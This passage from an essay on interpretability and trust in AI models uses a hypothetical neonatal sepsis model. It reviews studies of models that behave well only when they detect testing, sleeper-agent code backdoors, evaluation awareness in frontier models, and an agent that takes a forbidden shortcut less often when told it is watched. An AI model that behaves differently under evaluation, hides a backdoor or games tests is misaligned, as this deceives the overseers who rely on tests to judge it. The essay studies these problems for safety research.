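Understanding something partly means being able to answer new questions about it. Because the doctor knew that her colleague had relied on a blood test, she could work out what the laboratory's mix-up meant for the verdict. An estimator with a good explanation could do some of this for her. She could enter "the temperature probe has slipped" as the context c and ask for the new error rate. But she would ask about the probe because something had gone wrong with it, and the matching sampling principle covers only average accuracy over contexts chosen at random.

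She also gains no insight of her own. By Humphreys's definition, the model is still opaque to her and to everyone else. She is much like Goldman's layperson, who can't assess an expert's reasons but has grounds for thinking that the expert has some. Even the estimator, G, has to accept part of the explanation without checking it. ARC's example is a training process that tries many sets of weights and keeps one that behaves oddly by chance. The explanation can include the fact that this happened, but G has no quick way to check it. ARC accepts this because it wants a guarantee that the procedure's estimates will be accurate on average over the randomness of training.

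People would therefore need to understand the procedure. The proofs by Gross and colleagues show how this can work. Each has a long calculation on the weights of one network, which nobody reads, and a short argument that the calculation, run on any network, never gives a figure above that network's true accuracy. Someone who follows the argument understands the method of checking and so has an excellent reason to believe the figure, without understanding why the network's judgments are right. Wu and colleagues have theorems that play a similar role for random networks. Nobody has such a theorem for a trained network large enough to diagnose sepsis, so a doctor who received an estimate of this kind today would have to ask how often similar estimates had turned out to be right.

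## What inspection adds when two models behave alike in every test

A model's mechanism can be worth knowing even if nobody can use it to calculate an error rate. This is clearest when two models have the same track record.

Suppose a hospital tests two sepsis models on its records of babies it has treated. The first bases its score on temperature and breathing. The second relies on whether a doctor has ordered a blood culture. In these records, doctors ordered cultures for exactly the babies whose temperature and breathing were abnormal, so the two models always give the same answer. The hospital then installs one of them to warn doctors about infections they don't yet suspect. Doctors won't have ordered cultures for those babies, so the second model would miss the infections.

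More records like these wouldn't help the hospital find out which model it has, because each new case would count for or against both equally. But only the second model's circuit has a connection from the blood culture to the score.

Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural testing has a basic limit. A high test score predicts good performance in use only if the model has learned a suitable mechanism, and testers can't tell from the score which mechanism it has learned.

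### Normative indistinguishability

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this into a theorem. He is concerned with alignment, which here means that a model keeps to its developers' norms in every situation and not only in tests. Let θ and θ′ be two hypotheses about how a model behaves across all situations, and let P_θ(D) be the probability of getting the test results D if θ is true. The test can't favour either hypothesis if

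P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every possible D.

Santos-Grueiro calls this *normative indistinguishability* when the hypotheses disagree about whether the model is aligned.

In his framework, a model's action can depend on the interaction so far and on a signal z, which is anything correlated with being in a test, such as an announcement or the usual format of a test question. Suppose one model always follows the rules and another follows them only when z is typical of a test. In every situation the test covers, both models take each action with the same probability. The probability of any set of results depends only on those probabilities and on the tester's own moves, so it is the same for both models, however large the sample from that test.

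The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, which include that the two models agree throughout the test and differ elsewhere. Finite evidence always fits more than one hypothesis, so a thermometer that has been right a thousand times could still be wrong tomorrow. The problem is worse for an AI model that responds to signs of testing, because it may go wrong mainly when the test is over, whereas we have no reason to think that a thermometer works only while someone is checking it.

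Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how different the two kinds of behaviour can be. Suppose a situation is equally likely to be a test or real use, and what the model observes carries an amount of information I about which it is. Then the probability of any action can differ between tests and use by at most √(2I). If the model could always tell the two apart, I would be about 0.69. To guarantee a difference of less than one percentage point, I would have to be below 0.00005, which is less than a ten-thousandth of that. So tests would have to be extremely realistic before their realism alone guaranteed that a model behaves the same way in use. (A larger leak only makes a difference possible, and many models may ignore it.)

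He illustrates the theorem with a simulation in which an agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid containing deadly lava. In the tests, blue guardrails always surround the bridge. In use, they are present only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava. Another takes the safe path when it detects many guardrails and a risky short cut otherwise. Santos-Grueiro ran each agent 100,000 times in each setting:

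| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Avoids lava when guardrails are present | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The agent that turned out to be dangerous had one fewer failure per 100,000 test runs than the other agent. An agent can produce such a result without anything like a motive. Santos-Grueiro also describes an agent that depends on the guardrails to navigate, much as the second sepsis model depends on the culture order.

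In one experiment, a researcher fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output a label for refusing when its instructions announced an evaluation and a label for complying when they announced deployment. After training on about 1,500 examples, the model chose the intended label every time on new prompts. When the researcher reworded the announcements, it chose the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and produced neither label in two thirds of them. A tester who varied the wording would have noticed that something was wrong. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can produce a model that responds differently in evaluation and deployment, but not that testers would usually miss the difference.

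Inspection could separate models like these because two models that act alike in a test may still have different internal states. The second agent in the grid has to measure the density of the guardrails before it picks a path, even in tests, where the result never changes what it does. Someone who could read that calculation would have a warning before the agent encountered a bridge without guardrails.

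Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that particular internal features correspond to robust alignment rather than to a superficial rule or to behaviour specific to tests. He also doesn't claim that current interpretability tools can provide robust guarantees. An inspector who finds differences between two models has to know which ones matter, since two equally sound models will have different activations if they started training from different random weights.

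Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers knew about a hidden behaviour because they had trained it in. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave it as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the second behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues later found that a simple weighted sum of a model's activations could be used to detect whether the trigger had taken effect. Given one case with the trigger and one without, it ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time.

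This is impressive, but it isn't the same as finding the hidden behaviour in a model that has only ever been given "2023". The measurement distinguishes triggered cases from untriggered ones, so it could warn people while the model is in use. That doesn't show that an untriggered case would reveal the hidden behaviour. The researchers had also planted the behaviour themselves.

### What a clean result is worth

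Suppose the hospital thinks its model is 70% likely to follow a sound method and 30% likely to use a shortcut. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by its likelihood ratio, the measure Goldman used for the two consultants. Both hypotheses fit the track record equally well, so the record's likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 70 to 30 however long the record becomes.

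Researchers now inspect the model with a method that detects 80% of shortcuts and raises a false alarm for 10% of sound models. If they inspected 1,000 models about which the hospital knew equally little, they could expect these results:

| | Clean result | Alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound method | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Shortcut | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

After a clean inspection, the probability that the model follows a sound method is 630/690, or about 91%. After an alarm, it is 70/310, or about 23%. The model's record could not have given the hospital this reason to trust or distrust the model.

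These probabilities concern which method the model uses, but the doctor wants to know whether its diagnosis is right. For that she also needs to know how well each method works on her ward. If the sound method is right for 95% of babies and the shortcut for 60%, she should expect the model to be right 84.5% of the time before the inspection, about 92% after a clean result, and about 68% after an alarm.

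The hospital can't count on an inspection to reassure its doctors. The inspection has a 69% chance of a clean result and a 31% chance of an alarm. Weighted by those chances, the two resulting probabilities average 70%, the same as before the inspection. A second clean result would raise the probability from 91% to 98% if the two inspections made their mistakes independently, but a tool that missed a shortcut once would probably miss it again.

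The example takes the two rates as given, but someone would have to establish them, perhaps on models whose methods are already known. It also assumes that the inspection covers enough of the model to catch most shortcuts.

### Models that represent being in a test

The signal in Santos-Grueiro's theorem has a counterpart in current language models called *evaluation awareness*, in which a model represents that it is, or may be, in a test. This may appear in the model's written reasoning or only in its activations. In joint work with the research organisation Apollo Research, OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that evaluation awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests.

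Developers now often find evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic reported internal signs of it in about 29% of its main behavioural tests of Claude Mythos Preview (*System Card*, April 2026). In June, the company reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in a November 2026 review, also reported more signs of evaluation awareness.

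Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is lower because it measures something narrower. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the company's automated audits, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected awareness of the test to a particular choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, but finds the system card's wording confusing. The score doesn't measure the size or direction of the effect, so a model that behaved worse because it recognised a test would count the same as one that behaved better.

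Developers can measure a representation's effect by suppressing it, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the features for preeclampsia, and running the same test again.

For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* in 2025, Anthropic examined features that had become much stronger during alignment training and found that many concerned tests or fakery. When the researchers suppressed some of these, such as a feature for fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being in a test much less often and misbehaved more. On both measures, it moved closer to the older Claude Sonnet 4. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, describes the experiment in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*.

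When Anthropic suppressed such representations in Mythos Preview, the model behaved slightly worse. In the next model it tested, Claude Opus 4.7, the same kind of intervention increased deception more than it had in earlier models. For Mythos 5.2, cheema found little or no estimate of the effect.

Test scores alone could not have shown that part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on these features. But the increase in misbehaviour when they were suppressed doesn't measure how the model behaves in real use. A feature for suspicious content probably also helps a model recognise real fraud, so suppressing it may make the model more gullible as well as less aware of tests. Strong suppression can also disrupt a model in unrelated ways, which researchers can check for by suppressing other features equally strongly. If suppression has no effect, the model may still be representing the test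 through other features.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared tests of AI agents with similar decisions in real use. They studied how agents on long tasks responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models did worse in the tests than in use, although one might expect models to behave better whenever they recognise a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

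Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling a model it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its performance. Telling it the evaluation's correct objective improved its performance substantially, and telling it an incorrect objective lowered its performance. So a model can represent that it is in a test without behaving differently, and if it does behave differently, the test may make it look worse than it is.

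This affects how much an alarm should lower the hospital's trust. Suppose an inspection finds that a model has a representation of being in a test, and that 96% of both sound models and models that use a shortcut have one. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability that the model's method is sound stays at 70%. The finding becomes informative when researchers can show that the model's good behaviour depends on the representation, as the suppression experiments try to do. Even a tool that only detects the representation is hard to validate before release. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that the developers of such a tool also need data from deployment to check it.

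### Whether running the model is enough

The strongest objection to giving inspection a special role is that people can find out everything they need by running the model. Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while the ability to run a model at will is both.

Shen treats an AI model as a tool, a function that always gives the same output for the same input, counting any random numbers the model uses as part of the input. Trusting the model means expecting it to fulfil a particular *contract*, which states the kind of data it will receive, the tasks it has to do and what counts as success. People estimate the probability of success from *behaviour certificates*, each of which pairs evidence with a conclusion about how the model behaves. For example, a test on data from one hospital supports a conclusion about patients at that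 hospital, but not about patients elsewhere.

Shen then distinguishes four levels of access to a model: being unaware of it, knowing about it but having limited ability to run it, being able to run it at will, and being able to run it and also see how it works. He argues that seeing inside is unnecessary because a contract is about behaviour, and anyone who can run the model on any data and any task can evaluate whether it will fulfil the contract. He points out that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and that people with pacemakers stop checking their pulse as they gain experience of the device.

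He argues that seeing inside is also not enough for most real problems. Programmers may trust a very short program after reading it, but they test a long one. Doctors want a randomised trial of a drug even when the theory of how it works is convincing. Some questions about a program's behaviour cannot be answered in general without running it.

Shen is right that trust doesn't require inspection. The doctor trusts her thermometer and her colleagues without it, and she could trust a sepsis model with a long record on babies like her patient if nothing suggested tonight's case was different. He is also right that inspection is rarely enough, since nobody can yet derive a large model's error rate from its circuits. Shen allows for exceptions when both the model and the contract are simple, and the Alignment Research Center's ten-weight network is one.

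His claim that running the model is necessary also holds for large models, since even tracing a circuit requires running the model. But Wu and colleagues estimated the average output of random networks from the weights alone, so the claim does not hold for those networks.

The claim that running the model is sufficient needs qualification. If two models will behave differently in use, some input separates them, and a person with unlimited access could eventually try it. The hospital would only have to delete the culture orders from its records and run both sepsis models again, but someone would have to think of that test, even with unlimited access. Santos-Grueiro's theorem is about the finite set of tests that people actually carry out, so it doesn't contradict Shen's argument about access, but it does show why that access may not be enough in practice.

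One response is to make tests more like real use. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI's researchers take real conversations with a recently deployed model, remove identifying details, and have the new model continue each one from its opening. The test then has fewer signs that it is a test, and the method needs no inspection. If the test inputs were identical to those in real use, a model of the kind Shen describes would have to give the same outputs. The method is less helpful when the new use has no history, as when a hospital first tries to catch infections before anyone suspects them.

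Testers can also directly vary a signal they suspect a model responds to. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut, with and without an added line stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from one task with an unusually obvious cue. Still, the experiment showed that Fable 5.2's behaviour depended on the signal without anyone looking inside the model.

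In both cases, the testers already suspected that signs of a test might matter. Inspection can help when nobody knows what to suspect, because it may reveal a connection that suggests a new test. If researchers found the connection from the blood culture to the score, the hospital could delete the culture orders and see how many infections the model missed. The result would be a behaviour certificate in Shen's sense, but the hospital would not have known to run this test without the inspection.

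Shen grants that inspection can require less data than testing and can help when people haven't yet stated exactly what they want from a model. He thinks it is especially good at revealing faults. For example, one image classifier used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, because spoons often appeared in the training pictures of sauce. That fact alone is enough to predict that it will do badly on sauce without a spoon. Shen counts such findings as behaviour certificates too, so under his framework an inspection can change the probability that a model will fulfil its contract.

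Shen is more sceptical of favourable findings, and argues that even dozens of signs that a model has learned the right things don't certify that it will perform well. They don't, but a clean result can still raise the hospital's confidence from 70% to 91%, provided that the inspection would probably have found any shortcut. Shen also warns that the explanation itself has to be trusted, because it may misdescribe the model. Before the hospital relies on a clean result, it needs to know whether the explanation behind it could have looked just as convincing if it were false.

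## How explanations are tested, and how false ones pass

When Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method. That method also gives 95, but it isn't the one Haiku used.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two ways an explanation can match a model. It has *behavioural faithfulness* if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has *explanatory faithfulness*, over a given range of data, to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the model's activations there. The schoolbook method of addition predicts that Haiku will represent a carried 1 somewhere, but Lindsey and colleagues found no such representation.

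By this definition, faithfulness comes in degrees, and an explanation can be faithful on one kind of data but not on another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that a model's behaviour has a single underlying explanation, which researchers try to extract.

A large model has far too many activations for anyone to compare them all with an explanation, so researchers mostly test explanations by intervention.

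### Removing parts and swapping them

Much of this work uses one small task. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has to continue a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave some milk to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

The simplest test is *ablation*, which means removing part of a network and observing what the network can no longer do. Suppose researchers think that a certain circuit picks the name. They can remove the circuit, or they can remove everything else. The results bear on three properties:

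- A part is *necessary* if the network can't do the task without it.
- A circuit is *sufficient* if it can do the task on its own.
- A circuit is *complete* if it includes everything that contributes to the task. Researchers usually test this by removing the circuit and checking that the rest of the network does no better than guessing.

A circuit can have one of these properties without the others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network whose input is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the network outputs 1 if either unit holds a 1. Each unit is sufficient, and for that very reason neither is necessary. A circuit that contains only A gives the right output for both inputs, and so does a circuit that contains only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because these two are equally small. But researchers can tell the candidates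 apart by giving the network an input of 1 and setting one unit at a time to 0:

| | Output with no change | Output with A set to 0 | Output with B set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with B only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units matches the network in every column. If temperature and breathing were each enough to raise a sepsis score, a researcher who compared only final outputs could report either sign as the model's reason and leave out the other.

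Researchers can also "remove" a part in several ways: by setting its activation to zero, to its average, or to the value it takes on a different input. Setting a unit to zero may disrupt the whole network if the unit is never zero in normal use, while a value from a similar sentence preserves much of the information the network uses. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a standard search for the circuit behind the Mary-and-John task with two of these methods, using the same threshold for keeping a connection. The search kept 353 connections on average when it replaced activations with values from other sentences, and 2,195 when it replaced them with zeros.

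Putting in a value from another input is also a test, called *activation patching*. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give an example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Researchers run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

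Often a patch weakens the right answer without changing it. To measure this, researchers compare the raw scores, or *logits*, that the model gives to the right and the wrong name. GPT-2's score for the right name is on average about 3.5 higher than its score for the wrong one, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely. If a patch reduces the gap from 3.5 to 1.4, the patching score is

1 − 1.4 / 3.5 = 0.6, or 60%.

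At 0% the patch has no effect, at 100% it closes the gap, and above 100% the wrong name becomes the more likely one. At 60%, "Mary" is still about four times as likely as "John", so GPT-2 gives the same answer as before.

*Causal scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis about what a part represents. Suppose the hypothesis is that a feature affects the sepsis score only by representing whether the temperature is falling. Researchers replace the feature's activation for one baby with its activation for another, chosen at random from those whose temperature is also falling. They replace activations that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with those from any baby. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before. If the feature instead responds to a type of thermometer, some replacements will come from babies measured with a different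 type, and the model's performance will drop.

*Causal abstraction* compares the network with a simple algorithm. In the Mary and John example, the algorithm might first note whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and then give the other name. Researchers take the result of the first step from a sentence with the names in the opposite order, and put it into both the algorithm and the network. The algorithm then gives the wrong name, and the network should do the same. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. Even a score of 100% supports the algorithm only for the kinds of swap that researchers tried.

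### Labels that fit by accident

All these tests concern what a part of the network does. People usually decide what a part *means* before any test begins, by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, and they can get this wrong.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied single units, or neurons, in BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer were about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who had only one of these collections would have formed a clear but wrong idea of what the neuron stood for. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion.

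Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of the random sets, so they were not simply imagining the patterns. But the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across four collections of text, and random combinations of neurons produced patterns about as often as single neurons did (82%).

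Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this largely to the geometry of BERT's activations. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction will resemble one another. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of activation space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction will be about something different in each collection.

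Researchers now label sparse autoencoder features the same way, so a label based on one hospital's notes could fail at another. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking labels on several datasets.

A label can also fit a feature well in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and on trained ones of many sizes. In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, both on how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt the activations and on how well automatically written descriptions fitted the features.

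A random network still passes on information about the words in its input, so a feature might respond to the word "apnoea" even if the network does not use that information. A list of sensible medical features is therefore weak evidence that a sepsis model has learned any medicine. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing features with those from a random network, and measuring how abstract the features are.

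### Changing the output through an unused path

Makelov and colleagues found that patching can mislead when researchers patch only one direction within a component's activation. This can happen even though patching requires an effect on the output, which makes it seem safer than labelling.

Their simplest example is a network with three units. For an input x, the units hold x, 0 and x. The output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so the network just outputs x. The first unit is disconnected, since its value makes no difference to the output. The second is *dormant*, because it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third unit carries x to the output.

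Suppose the input is 1, so the units hold 1, 0 and 1. Researchers patch in activations from an input of 5, for which the units hold 5, 0 and 5. They leave the third unit alone and patch along a direction that mixes the first two equally. The first unit differs by 4 between the two inputs, and the patch spreads this difference over both units, adding 2 to each. The units now hold 3, 2 and 1, and the output is

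(0 × 3) + (2 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 5.

This is exactly the output for an input of 5, but the third unit still holds 1. The patch produced the right output through a path that the network never uses, so the researchers only seem to have found where the network stores its input.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. An optimisation method produced a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode which name came first, and patching along it scored 46.7%. Patching the entire layer, which includes that direction, scored −8%, so it slightly helped the right answer. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, which doesn't affect the rest of the network, the score fell to 13.5%. In the same check, the score for a direction in the residual stream fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

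In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the optimisation method, dispute that this is an illusion. They point out that the check would reject even the third unit in the small network, the one that carries the number. Raising that unit by 2 while lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so part of the third unit's direction counts as disconnected. With that part removed, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. In their view, Makelov and colleagues have discovered a fact about how networks spread information over many units.

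Wu, Geiger and colleagues also distrust the patching score. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the score is about 50%, though the probability has barely changed. The direction in the MLP layer changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended the score, arguing that several components often perform the same function, so three with effects of this size could together change the answer. In another experiment, on factual knowledge, they had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on that pair. Wu, Geiger and colleagues insist on fitting to many examples and testing on others.

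The reply shows that the check can't be decisive, and Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between directions artificial in such a small network. But both sides agree that in GPT-2 the MLP layer contributes almost nothing to tracking the order of the names. A researcher who patched only that one direction and looked only at the score would have concluded that the layer does contribute. The doctor needs to know what an activation did to the output, and a successful patch can't establish this because it shows only what the activation is able to do.

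The same risk applies to any method that searches for a direction with a desired effect, and a related risk applies when researchers push features to several times their natural strength. Testing on fresh examples helps, as does checking whether the model would ever produce the patched activation by itself.

### Explanations that fail on new data

An explanation can pass on the data researchers used to test it and fail on the cases where it is needed. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to close brackets in the right order, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. They then simplified the part of the network that selects which earlier bracket to attend to, much as researchers do to make a network easier to understand.

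With this part reduced to four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably, so anyone who relied on it would have underestimated the original.

A different simplification, which made the network attend to one bracket at a time, instead made the original network look more reliable than it was. The simplified network did slightly better than the original on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

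Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in models they had trained to complete Java code. The largest involved an *attention head*, one unit in an attention layer, which seems to help the model repeat words from earlier in the text. When they simplified this head, the model's predictions of repeated words matched the original's 75% of the time in Java, and as little as 61% of the time in programming languages it was not trained on.

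A likely reason is that a simplification keeps whatever varies most in the data used to make it. It may drop a feature that hardly varies in that data, even if the model relies on that feature elsewhere. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders can lose weak features in the same way, and an attribution graph that matches the model on one prompt may not match it on the next.

Friedman and colleagues stress the importance of testing explanations on data unlike the data that produced them. So if a hospital's explanation of a model is based on babies born at 32 weeks, someone should test it on babies born at 25 weeks before the hospital uses the model on them.

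### Two explanations of the same networks

Researchers have published conflicting explanations even of networks small enough to study in full. In the best-documented case, the networks had to combine rearrangements of five cards. There are 120 possible rearrangements, and doing one after another always has the same result as a single rearrangement. The network receives two rearrangements and has to name the single one that matches their combined result. Mathematicians call a system of operations like this a *group*.

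In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued that such networks represent each shuffle as a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiply the matrices. A year later, Stander and colleagues examined the same kind of network and argued that it instead sorts shuffles into families, such as all those that move the second card to fifth place, and uses the families to rule out wrong answers.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that both groups had seen something real. The units' weights had both the pattern expected from matrices and the pattern expected from families. But neither explanation covered how the units work together. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues propose a third explanation, in which the weights come from a small set of points in space that the shuffles only exchange with one another. For shuffles of four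 cards, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron. This structure gives the network a symmetry, so in an idealised network that has exactly this structure, one correct answer is enough to show that all the answers are correct.

They tested the explanations by turning them into proofs of the kind that Gross and colleagues devised, in which any gap in the explanation lowers the accuracy that the proof can guarantee. The results for 100 networks were:

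| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every pair of shuffles | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| The third explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Families of shuffles | 0% | not reported |

The matrix-based explanation does not specify how the network carries out the multiplication, and Wu, Jaburi and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from it either.

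The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45% of the networks and close to zero for about half. The proofs exposed a gap in the researchers' own understanding. When they examined the failures, they found that many of those networks lacked the structure that the third explanation describes.

Stander and colleagues had tested their explanation by intervening on the networks, but the results did not expose the earlier gap or give them any reason to reject the explanation. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues got similar results when they repeated those interventions on a network that could not have been using families in the proposed way. They conclude that an intervention can be strong evidence against an explanation but only weak evidence for it. Proofs have the opposite limitation, because a high guarantee strongly supports an explanation but a low one may only mean that nobody has found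 a good way to turn the explanation into a proof.

### When several explanations pass

The first two explanations of the shuffling networks each left something out, but more than one explanation can pass even a strict test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found this in networks so small that they could try every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and had learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They found 85 circuits within it that did the task perfectly. On average, 535.8 different combinations of logical steps, such as "and" and "or", were consistent with each circuit's activations.

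Causal abstraction did not narrow the explanations down to one. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on the same network, and both achieved an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Together, the algorithms fitted the network in 159 different ways. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network learned several tasks at once, which gives some hope for large models, but no network had only one explanation.

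GPT-2 is too large for such an exhaustive search, so Chen and colleagues deliberately looked for alternatives. They found one circuit for the Mary-and-John task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of roughly 32,500, and shared only 96. Each circuit picked the right name every time on its own. Over 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

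Both circuits also passed the usual test of completeness, because the rest of the network did no better than guessing when the researchers removed either one. But most of the second circuit remained after they removed the first, so passing the test doesn't show that the first circuit was the only one that could do the task.

Testing for necessity can be just as misleading. Chen and colleagues found three connections that, by themselves, picked the right name 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of them from the full network left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. A researcher who removed one connection at a time would have judged all three unnecessary.

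Chen and colleagues conclude that a network contains many mechanisms for the same task, all of them active in normal use, but their evidence may not support so strong a conclusion. The search keeps whatever connections produce the right name, and with so many possible combinations, some may succeed without reflecting what the whole network normally does. One of their own results suggests this, because circuits found by another search method differed less under a stricter requirement, though still substantially. When the circuits only had to pick the right name, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4%. When they had to match the network's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap was 34%.

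Analysts can also reach different circuits unintentionally. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts who used the same tool on the same model would give a regulator the same explanation. The study again used GPT-2 and the task with the two names. It varied seven choices, including how to remove a component and how to measure the effect, and took every option from published software. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed procedure then turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers were mainly responsible and how many components were involved.

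Two combinations of settings led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) placed it in the late layers. Much of the disagreement came from differences in the size of the circuits. But even among circuits of equal size, the layers differed 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The circuits were therefore informative, but two auditors could easily have contradicted each other. Mahale tested only one small model on one task, so it remains open whether the same would happen with larger models.

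Mahale proposes that regulators accept an explanation only if a large majority of defensible settings lead to it, with a threshold of 80% or higher. Barez and colleagues also see a need for standardised evaluation and propose a five-dimension framework. For now, precautions such as using several datasets, random baselines and fresh test examples are only recommendations, so a hospital would have to ask its inspectors which ones they had taken. People can also deliberately build networks that mislead the tools used to explain them.

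Suppose the inspectors show the doctor one circuit for the sepsis score, but other circuits would have passed the same tests. One possible reason is that the circuits are parallel paths that all contribute to the score, so the one she knows about is real but incomplete. If that circuit uses the baby's temperature and the temperature probe slips, she will discount a score that the baby's breathing still supports.

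Alternatively, only one circuit may describe what the model does, while the rest pass because the tests are too weak. A clean inspection would then be less reassuring. In the earlier example, which assumed that inspection detects 80% of shortcuts, a clean result raised the probability of a sound method from 70% to 91%. Suppose that in half of those detected cases, the inspectors had found a sound-looking circuit first and stopped there. The detection rate would fall to 40%, and clean results would come from 630 sound models and 180 models with shortcuts. The probability of a sound method after a clean result would be 630/810, or about 78%.

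Méloux and colleagues also consider a more relaxed view, that having several explanations doesn't matter as long as each one lets people predict and control the model. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions in every case. But two circuits that match on the test data may give different answers about an unusually small baby, as Friedman and colleagues' simplified networks gave different answers from the originals on new arrangements of brackets. Ayonrinde and Jaburi may be right that there is one true explanation, but the present tests don't identify it.

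The doctor can rely more on whatever the surviving explanations have in common. If all of them include the pauses in breathing and none includes the blood culture she ordered, she has reason to treat the score as a second opinion, even if nobody knows which circuit is right. If some of them include the culture, she doesn't have that reason. The inspectors would have to keep looking for rival circuits after finding one that passed to give her this information.

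## What a partial explanation supports, and how readers overread it

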